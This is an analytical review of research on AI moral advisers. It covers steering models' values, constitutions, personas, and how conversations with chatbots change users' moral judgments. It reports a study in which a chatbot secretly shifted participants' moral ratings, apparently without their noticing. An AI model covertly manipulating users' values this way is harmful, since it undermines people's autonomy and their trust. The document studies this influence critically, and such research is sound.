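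The researchers started with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, which they had first trained to be helpful but not safe. For each constitution, a much larger model rewrote harmful answers to fit the text. For example, the rewritten answer to a question about how to ruin a colleague's reputation would be a refusal, with reasons in the spirit of that constitution. They then trained each version of Mistral on 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The rewritten answers covered many kinds of harm in the "broad" versions, and only harassment or only illegal acts in the "narrow" versions.

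To see whether an outlook carried over, the researchers asked each version about 360 statements that had nothing to do with the training examples, such as whether it would say "I have a duty to follow certain moral rules". The table gives the percentage of statements from its own outlook that each version agreed with:

| Constitution | Before training | Broad | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
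|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 61 | 82 | 84 | 75 |
| Deontological | 63 | 63 | 96 | 94 |
| Virtue | 93 | 90 | 95 | 91 |
| Subordinate | 57 | 33 | 68 | 63 |

The consequentialist results are the clearest. Learning to refuse harassment for consequentialist reasons made the model more utilitarian about other subjects and cut its agreement with deontological statements from 63% to 32%. Broad consequentialist training cut it to 13%. Broad deontological training reduced agreement with utilitarianism from 61% to 16% but left agreement with deontology unchanged, while narrow deontological training raised agreement with deontology to over 90%. It isn't obvious why only the narrow training raised it.

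The test shows very little about virtue ethics, because the original model already agreed with 93% of the statements. The broad subordinate model hedged on most of the statements about deferring to authority, agreeing with only a third and explicitly rejecting just 5%.

A model can also agree with a theory's statements without holding the theory. The deontological model trained only on illegal acts agreed with 94% of the deontological statements, but also with 60% of the utilitarian ones. Kahane and colleagues pointed out that people mix rival principles too. A user who picked "Kantian" would want an adviser that sets aside rival principles when they conflict with Kantian ones.

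These are also tests of constitutions, since each outlook came from a written text, but they don't show whether a model follows particular lines. One article of the deontological constitution says that obligations to dependents, and to people one has promised something, still apply even when others could achieve better results. That is almost the woman's situation, but the training examples were about harassment and crime, and the statements were general, so nobody knows what the model would tell her about her father. The consequentialist text would be hard to test line by line anyway, because it accepts both maximising the good and doing "enough" good, which can lead to different advice.

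For a constitution that a user writes herself, there is even less to go on, since the superego agent's benchmarks used no user's creed.

### Turning a value up or down

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a slider for values. They define a text's "intensity" as how strongly it supports or opposes a value, on a scale from −10 to 10. They call a model steerable if a user can request an intensity and get a response with roughly that intensity.

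Checking this requires measuring intensity, usually by having a language model rate it, but these ratings are unreliable. Kim and colleagues had several models rate 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value. In 48% of cases, one model rated a text as supporting the value and another rated the same text as opposing it.

The researchers got better results from ranking. A judge model ranks the response among five other texts whose intensities they have already estimated. After three rounds with different texts, a statistical formula turns the positions into a score. With ranking, the sign of the score, which shows whether a text supports or opposes a value, changed in 29% of cases and matched human labels more often (86.8% against 82.5%). That is a clear improvement, but 29% is still a lot of disagreement.

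Kim and colleagues used this measure to test ten models on 500 prompts. They used 32 values from four frameworks: the Schwartz values, moral foundations, Ross's duties and a list of rights. In the main version, they told the model to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. They label these settings +2, +1, −1 and −2.

Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 shifted far in both directions, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 shifted little, especially downwards. When told to strongly reject benevolence, those two answered much as they would have without the instruction. GPT-4.1 and the other three models were in between.

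The values also differed in how easily they shifted. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower. Security was already high in the default answers, so it had little room to rise and mostly fell. On a settings page, the sliders for these values would all look the same, but the woman could move "security" from the middle to the top and see no change in the advice.

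Some of this resistance may be deliberate, since a company might well train its model not to write as though kindness were worthless. Few users would want to strongly reject benevolence anyway, though some might reasonably want to give conformity less weight.

When Kim and colleagues set two similar values at once, the effects roughly added up, but when the values were opposed, the models tended to follow one and neglect the other. For example, when they told the models to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one of the two often fell sharply while the other fell slightly or even rose.

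They also set five values at once, with one at +2, two at +1, one at −1 and one at −2. The value at +2 largely determined the result. Negative settings weakened a value but seldom reversed it. A positive setting could also fail to strengthen a value. For example, when universalism was set to +2, conformity could go down even though it was set to +1.

This matters for weights because the smaller ones are supposed to count too. If the woman sets benevolence to "strongly" and security to "slightly", which is about as close as these instructions come to her 0.6 and 0.4, she may get advice that gives little consideration to her income. Kim and colleagues didn't test that pair in a dilemma, so this is a guess based on their five-value results.

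Even a model that passed this test perfectly wouldn't be applying her weights. Kim and colleagues estimate intensities separately for each value and say that the scores aren't comparable across values. A 6 for benevolence and a 6 for security therefore don't represent equal amounts, but the additive rule requires comparing them. Their test can show that a response became more supportive of loyalty, but not that it became supportive enough to outweigh the job.

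One of their experiments does check answers to actual questions. They used 5% of a set of opinion polls to build value profiles for 22 groups of Americans, defined by attributes such as party, religion and income. They then had three models predict each group's most common answer to poll questions. Giving a model the profile, rather than just the group's name, raised average accuracy by two to five percentage points, to between 56% and 59%. So the profiles seem to contain some information that affects verdicts. The gain is small, however, and results for whole groups are weak evidence of how well a model would follow one person's profile.

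### When other values move too

The woman might raise loyalty and find that the adviser has also become more traditional. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, tried to measure such side effects. They showed models scenes from everyday life in 12 countries, each with an action that supports or violates a value, and asked them to rate their agreement with the action from 1 to 5. They converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and averaged them to get a score for each of the ten Schwartz values. They then tried to change one value and measured all ten scores again.

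The change in the targeted value is the "gain", which is positive if the value moved as intended. They measure side effects in two ways:

- **Shift per unit of gain.** If security gains 0.2 and tradition rises by 0.1, tradition has moved by half as much as the target.
- **Values moving together.** For each pair of values, they calculate whether the two tend to shift together from scene to scene. They combine these correlations into one number, called nVAT, which is low when values shift independently.

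The gains from prompting were very uneven. Chen and Shen put two, four or eight examples in the prompt to raise a model's score for security or to lower its score for power, stimulation or hedonism. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score for hedonism fell by as much as 0.83, and GPT-4o mini's by at most 0.06. When the examples were meant to lower stimulation, GPT-4o mini's score for it rose every time, by 0.11 to 0.18.

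The figures for values moving together are much more alike. nVAT stays between 0.09 and 0.15 across all the prompting results, although Chen and Shen conclude that similar gains can come with very different side effects. The size of the effect is also hard to judge. Their formula would give at least 1 if it counted each value's perfect correlation with itself, so they presumably left out those self-correlations. In that case, the typical correlation between two values' shifts was about 0.03 to 0.05, too small for most users to notice.

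Particular pairs of values can differ from the average, though. Conformity, tradition and security were often the values most tied to others, so security may be one of the harder values for the woman to keep fixed while she adjusts the rest.

Training didn't clearly do better than prompting. Chen and Shen trained a small Qwen model to give less weight to power, using either supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers or direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse ones. Across six measurements during training with each method, the best gain was 0.029 with fine-tuning and 0.125 with preference optimisation. Fine-tuning moved the value the wrong way in four of its six measurements. (Chen and Shen write that fine-tuning produced the higher gains, but their table shows the opposite.) Prompting the same model had achieved gains of 0.07 to 0.09, so an adviser that puts the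 user's settings in a prompt may not lose much by skipping training.

Their measure penalizes every side effect, even ones a user would welcome. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Power is beside achievement and across from universalism. People who care more about one value tend to care more about its neighbours, so a model that raised benevolence without changing universalism might seem odd.

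In *Steering Geometry* (September 2026), Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues compared this circle with what happens inside models. A model produces long rows of numbers, called activations, as it processes text, and researchers can change its behaviour by adding a pattern known as a steering direction to these numbers. Abootorabi and colleagues computed a direction for each of 20 values and checked whether values that are close on the circle had similar directions. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

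The best method compares the model's activations for answers that express a value with its activations for neutral answers. It reached a correlation of 0.51 in a version of Qwen3.5-9B without instruction tuning (the training that turns a raw model into an assistant) and 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version. Other methods, which search directly for a pattern that produces the desired output, had correlations close to zero.

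Both kinds of method changed the targeted value about equally well, but only those that matched the circle also tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones. A test that measures only the value the user adjusted therefore can't distinguish the two kinds, even though they would give her different advice on questions involving other values.

It is less clear whether she should want the version that matches the circle. The circle describes what is typical of people, but an individual can care strongly about values on opposite sides of it. An ambitious doctor who is also devoted to her patients would be better off with sliders that move separately, because she needs to raise achievement without lowering benevolence.

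An earlier study suggests that describing a person is an especially imprecise way to set a model's values. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (Kang, Wang et al., 2025) tested two small models with short role descriptions, each with a name, gender, job and personality type. On average, a role changed 14.6 of 17 values in one model and 7.7 in the other, while adjusting a single internal feature changed about four in each. This is a drawback for a user who wants to adjust one value, but a user who names a person to emulate wants many values to change, as long as they change to match that person.

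### Playing a person

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models play 100 invented characters. In each role, the model answered the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard test of how much someone cares about each of the five original moral foundations. It answered each question ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5.

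"Robustness" is how consistently a model answers while playing one character, and "susceptibility" is how much its answers change between characters. Robustness varied widely between models. When the same character answered the same question again, the typical spread was about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 points for the least consistent models, such as Grok 4. Between characters, the typical spread was 0.66 to 1.04 points, depending on the model.

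So the models do respond to who they are playing, by much more than random variation would explain. For an adviser, both results are useful. If the woman asks about her father on Monday and again on Friday, her "aunt" shouldn't have changed her mind for no reason. (The researchers used a setting that keeps randomness low, and consistency dropped quickly when they raised it.)

But Costa and colleagues had no answers from real people to compare with the models' answers. A model that played the aunt as stern every time would score very high for robustness even if the aunt was easy-going. Susceptibility scores don't measure accuracy either, since a model can exaggerate the differences between people as well as miss them.

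In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) compared four characters for an assistant: a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor and a "virtue exemplar". Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played each character in six dilemmas, such as whether to report fraud at work. Each conversation had three rounds. Trained coders rated the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities, including support for the user's autonomy, recognition of emotions and willingness to challenge the user.

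The virtue exemplar had the highest overall score (5.36), followed by the guardian angel (4.86), the Socratic character (4.60) and the counsellor (3.13). This ranking depends heavily on the scoring method. Wu and colleagues multiply each character's average rating by a measure of how even its six ratings are. The Socratic character had the highest average, 5.95 against the exemplar's 5.64, but the exemplar's ratings were the most even. That isn't surprising, because Wu and colleagues had instructed the exemplar to combine the strengths of the other three characters.

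The exemplar is a general description of a wise person, based partly on Zagzebski's theory, rather than a particular person. In the last round, the researchers asked each character what it would choose in the user's place. But value neutrality was one of the six qualities rated, and replies got the top rating for it if they avoided a judgment and turned the question back to the user. An adviser that plainly told the woman what her aunt would do would therefore lose points.

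The test with Dennett at least involved a named person, but it measured only whether the model sounded like him. None of this evidence shows that a model can give a particular person's judgment on a question the person hasn't already answered.

### A test that asks the user

Most of these tests measure which values a text expresses, which statements a model endorses, or what style of help it gives. These are reasonable things to measure, and testing them is easy because another language model can usually do the marking. But the woman needs to know whether the advice follows from what she chose, and none of the researchers asked a user whether it did. Asking users which advice they like is not enough, since Park and colleagues' participants often preferred an adviser whose recommendation went against their own profile.

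A better test wouldn't be very complicated:

1. The woman makes her selection, whichever kind it is.
2. The adviser answers a large set of dilemmas twice, once with her selection and once with a stranger's. The researchers keep 20 dilemmas in which the two recommendations differ.
3. She sees both recommendations for each dilemma, unlabelled and in random order. The researchers remove any wording that would give the answer away, such as "as your aunt would say".
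4. She says which recommendation follows from her selection and, separately, which one she would take.

If she were only guessing, she would pick the right recommendation in at least 15 of the 20 dilemmas about 2% of the time. If the researchers have to search through a thousand dilemmas in the second step to find 20 where the recommendations differ, the setting has little effect.

She could also do well just by picking the recommendation she likes, since she chose settings that suit her. To check for this, the researchers could show her the stranger's selection and ask which recommendation follows from it. It also helps to keep the two questions in the fourth step separate. If she correctly identifies the advice that follows from her selection but wouldn't take it, the software has followed her selection, and the problem is what she selected.

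Weights and constitutions allow a stricter check. With weights, the researchers can calculate what the model should recommend. They could give it the original scores for keeping her father at home and for the care home, then raise the weight on loyalty in small steps. The recommendation should switch once, at 0.5. With a constitution, they could add one line, such as "losing my only income counts as serious harm", and see whether the advice changes in cases about jobs but not in others.

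Checking whether the software follows a theory is harder, because the woman may not know what Kantianism implies. Kantian philosophers would have to judge the answers alongside her, and they won't always agree. If they split evenly on a case, that case can't count against the software.

When the user chooses a person to emulate, that person is the best judge of how well the software does it. If the aunt is willing, she could write down what she would tell her niece in each of the same 20 dilemmas before she sees the answers the software generated in her name.

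## Should the selection stay fixed?

An adviser that follows the woman's selection perfectly will keep following it even after she stops agreeing with it. She may have chosen "Kantian" when her father was healthy, and three years of nursing him could well have changed her view of how far a promise binds her. Or she could just be exhausted this month and want permission to break her word. Software that lets her change the setting whenever she likes serves her well if her view has changed, but badly if she is only exhausted.

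### Making it hard to change

Rautenbach and Keet want designers to make changing a theory difficult, so that users do it as rarely as possible. In Genet, nobody may alter a stored theory while the adviser is running, and any edited version counts as a new theory. Rautenbach and Keet deliberately left out of the files any fields for recording how a person's ethics develops.

One reason is that small edits can have large effects. In the trolley problem, a runaway train will kill five people unless the software diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Under utilitarianism the software diverts the train, and under the Ten Commandments it doesn't, because diverting the train means killing someone. Changing Genet's yes-or-no entry on whether consequences decide what is right could therefore lead to four more deaths. A series of small edits could also turn one theory into another, or into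 something incoherent.

The other reason is "moral chameleonism", which means changing one's moral outlook to suit each occasion. Someone who is a Kantian until her principles cost her money, and then an egoist until the bill is paid, isn't much of a Kantian. A menu would let her do this in seconds. (Rautenbach and Keet also praise Genet for "easy switching" between theories, but there they presumably mean that one machine can serve people with different ethics.)

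The worry about chameleons is a good one, but the argument from small edits also counts against a lock. If a small mistake can lead to deaths, so can a small mistake in the user's first selection, and a lock preserves it. Someone who picked a theory from a menu without knowing much about it has quite likely made such a mistake. A lock also blocks users who have reconsidered along with those who are looking for an excuse. A waiting period might work better, since a week's delay would do little harm to a user who has really changed her mind, unless she needs an answer sooner, for example to meet a care home's deadline.

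### An assistant that only asks questions

Lara and Deckers object to settings altogether. Once the user has entered her values, she can do little except accept or reject the advice, and nothing prompts her to question those values. They suspect that trusting the machine would make her even less likely to question them.

Their Socratic assistant therefore stores no selection. The user would propose an answer, and the assistant would ask whether her factual claims have evidence behind them, what she means by her key words, whether her argument is valid and whether she knows that most people would disagree. Using sensors, it might also point out that she has slept badly or hasn't eaten. The user would then make the decision, and the assistant would advise her on how to carry it out.

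The woman might say that putting her father in a home would be abandoning him. The assistant could ask her whether a daughter who visits every day has abandoned her father, and how she knows he would be unhappy there.

The assistant is supposed to favour no ethical theory, but some theory-centrism remains because its designer still decides what counts as good reasoning. Lara and Deckers want it to check that all of a user's judgments fit under one ultimate criterion. Suppose the woman says that she should keep her promise out of respect for her father, whatever the consequences, and also that she should move him because everyone would be happier. The assistant would ask her for a higher criterion that reconciles the two. W. D. Ross, who left such conflicts to intuition, would have refused to give one.

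Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, doubts that a Socratic assistant could be neutral, since something has to determine which questions it asks. That seems right, because even a fair question like "Have you thought about your own health?" nudges the user towards the care home.

### Inferring values from a person's records

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, agree that fixed settings are a mistake, but for a different reason. They argue that people often learn what they value by looking at their past choices, and that those choices also change their values. Users asked for their values at the start may therefore not know them yet. The paper criticizes the adviser that two of its authors, Giubilini and Savulescu, proposed in 2017.

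The proposed alternative, iSAGE, is a language model trained further on text that the user picks, such as diary entries, social media posts and conversations about moral problems. It could also draw on her email, calendar and spending. When she asked for advice, the reply would be that someone with her history tends to put one value above another and would therefore probably choose a certain option. The reply would also include a confidence level and the evidence used, so that she could disagree.

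In the main example of iSAGE, Alex cares about her family and visits them every holiday until a new job takes up her time. iSAGE detects that the gaps between visits are growing and suggests video calls before her next trips. It also tells her that, over the past year, her career has become more important to her relative to her family. Alex can then decide whether she wants to become someone with those priorities.

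The designer of such a system has to decide when behaviour is evidence of a value. Alex's calendar might show that she cares more about her career, or only that she needs the money. The woman's records would show her missing more and more work. The software could infer that she values her father above her job, when she had nobody else to sit with him. The designer also has to decide how many years of records to use and how much more weight to give the recent ones.

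Records include a person's failures too. If an environmentalist flies four times a year, iSAGE would point out that her actions don't match what she says. This could be useful, but it leaves open whether she should fly less or change how she sees herself as an environmentalist. Giubilini and colleagues admit that learning of the mismatch might make her give up on the cause. They also worry that users could lose confidence in their ability to describe themselves. iSAGE is only a design so far, and nobody has tested whether a model can infer one person's changing ethics this way.

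### The anchoring problem

Lang calls the general difficulty the "anchoring problem". An adviser can "drop anchor" and hold on to the values the user started with, but then it ignores real changes of mind. Or it can "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values she expresses today, but then it goes along with every excuse.

Lang's adviser keeps two models of its user, one of the person she is and one of the person she wants to be. Its advice is meant to bring the first closer to the second. Suppose it reminds the woman that she wants to be someone who keeps her word, and she replies that this isn't what she wants. There are three possible explanations:

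- The adviser got her wrong from the start.
- She has really changed.
- She still holds the value but finds it too hard to live by at the moment, or doesn't understand herself very well.

The first two are fairly easy to tell apart, because she would say "I never thought that" in one case and "I no longer think that" in the other. But people making excuses say the same things, and often believe them.

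Lang's solution is "co-reasoning". The adviser explains its doubts and asks what has changed, and the user answers. The user doesn't have to defend her new value, only the claim that her values have changed. The more sudden, drastic and unexplained the change, the more explanation the adviser requires before it updates its models. Feeling that she is betraying herself suggests weakness of will, while finding her old value foreign suggests a real change. Neither sign is decisive. For example, Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, but his guilt doesn't show that he should have turned Jim in.

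This leaves the designer with a lot to settle, including a theory of how values change and a standard of proof. According to Lang, users can't set these themselves. If the adviser used its rules to approve a change to those same rules, it would lose the authority it had relied on to approve the change.

Co-reasoning sounds better than either extreme, but it could be hard on the people who most need to revise their values. A woman who has been up since four with a sick parent isn't in a good position to argue with software about whether she has really changed. Lang says the adviser wouldn't veto her decision or coerce her. But until she convinced it, it would keep basing its advice on values she says aren't hers. The adviser should probably accept what she says straight away and tell her which of her earlier statements conflict with it.

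### A deontological model and a utilitarian one

The adviser may itself cause some of the changes in the user's values that, in all these proposals, it is supposed to notice, question or resist. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, one that answered on deontological principles (rules that hold whatever the consequences) and one on utilitarian principles, and randomly assigned 124 people to one or the other. Participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their model before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more.

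The researchers needed a way to measure the two inclinations separately. Counting how often someone accepts a harmful act isn't enough, because a person may accept harm out of concern for the outcome or because harm doesn't bother them much. They used a method called process dissociation, which the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone leads to a better result overall, so utilitarians should accept the harm and deontologists should reject it. In the other ten, a similar harm achieves too little to be worth it, so both should reject it. The scores are:

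- utilitarian inclination (U) = share of harms rejected when harm doesn't pay − share rejected when it does
- deontological inclination (D) = share of harms rejected when harm pays ÷ (1 − U)

U measures how much the person's answers depend on outcomes. D measures how often they reject harm once the formula has allowed for that.

For example, Ann rejects nine of the ten harms that don't pay and four of the ten that do. Her U is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and her D is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Ben rejects five and four, so his U is 0.1 and his D is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. Both accept harm in six of the ten cases where it pays, so a simple count would make them equally utilitarian. But Ann scores higher on both measures, because she cares about outcomes and also dislikes harm. (The formula fails if U is 1, since it would then divide by zero. For this reason Lyu and colleagues left out five people across their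 two experiments who gave purely utilitarian answers.)

Each model strengthened its own inclination and left the other roughly unchanged. The table shows the gap between the two groups in standard deviations (*d*):

| | Before | Right after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological inclination | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian inclination | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These are large effects. Lyu and colleagues describe the later decline as slight, although the first gap shrank by about two-fifths and the second by a quarter. They also suggest that utilitarian changes last longer, because only the deontological group's drop was statistically significant. But the two drops were similar (0.23 and 0.16 points), so this is weak evidence that one change lasts longer than the other.

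Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas all three times. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit the effect of memory, and take the lasting gap as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. Some may have, but others may just have remembered their earlier conclusions about each case.

### Effects on policy views

The second experiment tested whether the change carried over to other topics. It had 274 American participants, including a control group who judged the dilemmas without a model. Compared with that group, people who used the deontological model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination and 0.75 lower on utilitarian inclination. The utilitarian model raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67 standard deviations and left deontological inclination about the same.

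Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies from 1 to 7 on how much they agreed with each and how likely they were to vote for it. The policies included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. Neither model had been set up to discuss politics. The deontological model, through its effect on deontological inclination, lowered agreement with ten of the policies and the likelihood of voting for all 11, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The utilitarian model had no significant effect through utilitarian inclination.

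Lyu and colleagues had predicted this. People with strong deontological inclinations don't want to take part in something that might be wrong, and supporting a new policy feels more like taking part than leaving things alone does. Utilitarians have to estimate costs and benefits, and they can disagree about those estimates. However, the experiment presented every policy as new. Asking about the repeal of an existing law would have helped separate resistance to change from dislike of these particular policies.

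The policy figures also estimate only indirect effects, meaning the influence that passed through the measured inclination. They don't establish that people who talked to the deontological model liked the policies less overall than the control group did. The researchers asked about the policies right after the dilemmas, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

### Two other experiments

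Two more experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on how long such changes last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot had secret instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below it. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

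The ratings moved in the instructed direction. High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks later, the averages were 6.8 and 4.7. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger over time, but the changes after the first day weren't statistically significant.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. Drift probably doesn't explain the immediate effect, since high ratings in the neutral rounds didn't fall that day. But they had fallen by the follow-up, so some of the apparent lasting persuasion may be drift. Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because they found both kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can like someone they know is trying to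 persuade them.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai's *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) studied models that weren't trying to persuade anyone. Its 200 American participants gave written advice on three real dilemmas. In one, which is quite close to the woman's, a 23-year-old who does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease two hours away, while the family is running short of money.

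For the second dilemma, 150 participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the model to help them think, without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. After each dilemma, participants completed a questionnaire based on the Schwartz values. Compared with the readers, those who had talked to a model moved towards personal values, such as achievement and power, and away from social ones, such as benevolence and tradition. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which participants answered without AI in the same half-hour session.

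| | Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | Teng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | Answer on one theory's principles | Push the rating in a set direction | Help without recommending |
| Amount of conversation | 20 dilemmas | Four five-minute chats | One chat of up to ten minutes |
| Last thing measured | Verdicts on the same dilemmas | Ratings of the same acts | General values, after a new dilemma |
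| Time of last measurement | Two weeks later | Two weeks later | The next task |
| Change still there? | Yes, but smaller | Yes | No |

Persuasion may last longer than neutral help, and longer conversations may matter too, but the experiments also measured change differently. In the two that found lasting changes, participants went back to the same cases they had discussed, so remembering their earlier conclusions would be enough to produce the result. Rahman and colleagues gave their participants a new dilemma and new questionnaire items each time. Theirs was the only experiment to test for a lasting change on questions that participants hadn't already discussed with a model, and it found none within the same session.

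### What this means for people who choose

In all three experiments, the researchers assigned participants to a model or a direction, so the results don't show how choosing an adviser affects a user. A user who picks "Kantian" for herself may already think like a Kantian, leaving the adviser less room to change her. Or she may trust the adviser more because she chose it, and change more. None of the experiments compared theories with weights, constitutions or people to emulate, so nobody knows whether one kind of choice changes users more than another.

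A change isn't necessarily bad, either. If the woman hears a good argument for the care home and accepts it, the adviser has helped her. It is more worrying if she chose "Kantian" for help with one promise and became less willing to support compulsory vaccination without ever thinking about vaccines.

Such influence is a particular problem for an adviser like iSAGE, which keeps inferring the user's values from her writing. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's written advice contained ideas and words from their conversations with the model. The share of their vocabulary that matched the model's messages was five to seven percentage points higher for messages sent to them than for messages the same model sent to somebody else. If the woman's diary contains phrases from last month's chats, the software could record its own suggestions as changes in her ethics. To avoid this,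 the software would at least need a dated copy of what she wrote before she started using it.

### Losing the skill

Even advice that doesn't change a user's values could make her worse at moral judgment, as Volkman and Gabriels feared a single oracle would. Someone who always gets a ranked list of options may stop noticing what the list leaves out. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this "moral deskilling". A fixed selection seems to make the problem worse, because the user does her only real moral thinking when she sets up the software.

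*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that AI should teach people to decide for themselves. It claims that, with some precautions in its design, a neutral assistant that works through dialogue could do this better than a human teacher using the same method. Volkman and Gabriels have similar hopes for their panel of AI mentors. This approach is reasonable for someone who wants to learn, but someone who wants an answer soon will probably skip the assistant's questions.

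None of the three experiments measured moral skill, so they provide no evidence for either the worry or the reply. A simple test would have users spend six months with an adviser and then work through new dilemmas without it. Judges who didn't know which adviser each user had used could record what the users overlooked.

In the meantime, revising a selection may itself be good practice. To add an exception to a constitution, the woman has to think about which cases it should cover, so she learns much more than she would by moving a slider.

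### Switch, adjust, amend or replace

Suppose that by autumn the father's memory has failed. He has forgotten the promise and no longer recognises the house. The woman thinks he should now move, but her adviser still advises her to keep him at home.

If she chose a theory, she can only **switch** to another. She may not need to, because her ethics may be the same even though the facts have changed. A Kantian could reasonably treat a promise differently when the person it was made to can no longer insist on it or release her from it. If she switches to utilitarianism because of this one case, she will also get different advice about lying, charity and other matters, though she will almost certainly notice the switch.

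Weights are the easiest to adjust and to cheat with. With the original scores, lowering the weight on loyalty from 0.55 to 0.45 is enough to change the advice from "keep him at home" to "care home". A few changes that small, each made on a bad evening, could reverse her priorities within a year without her ever deciding to. Lowering the weight would also be the wrong fix here. She cares about loyalty as much as before, but staying at home no longer serves it as well, so the scores need updating.

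She can **amend** a constitution by adding one line: "My promise about the house ends when he no longer knows where he is." Her other rules stay the same, and she can record the date and her reason. If she adds the exception the night before she signs the care home's forms, she can later notice the timing and question it. Over the years, though, amendments pile up and start to contradict each other.

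A person is the hardest selection to revise. A user who chose her aunt can't edit the aunt's judgment on one subject, and if she replaces her with somebody else, she loses the aunt's judgment on every other subject. Adding a second person would be less drastic. If the aunt is alive, she may have changed her mind, and the software won't reflect that unless someone updates it. The reputation of a dead exemplar can also change, as Jean Vanier's did, and a user who had named him would have had good reason to replace him at once.

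Whichever she chose, she can rerun her ten past decisions before she saves the change. If the advice about her father changes but those ten answers don't, she should ask herself why she is making the change, though she may well have a good reason.
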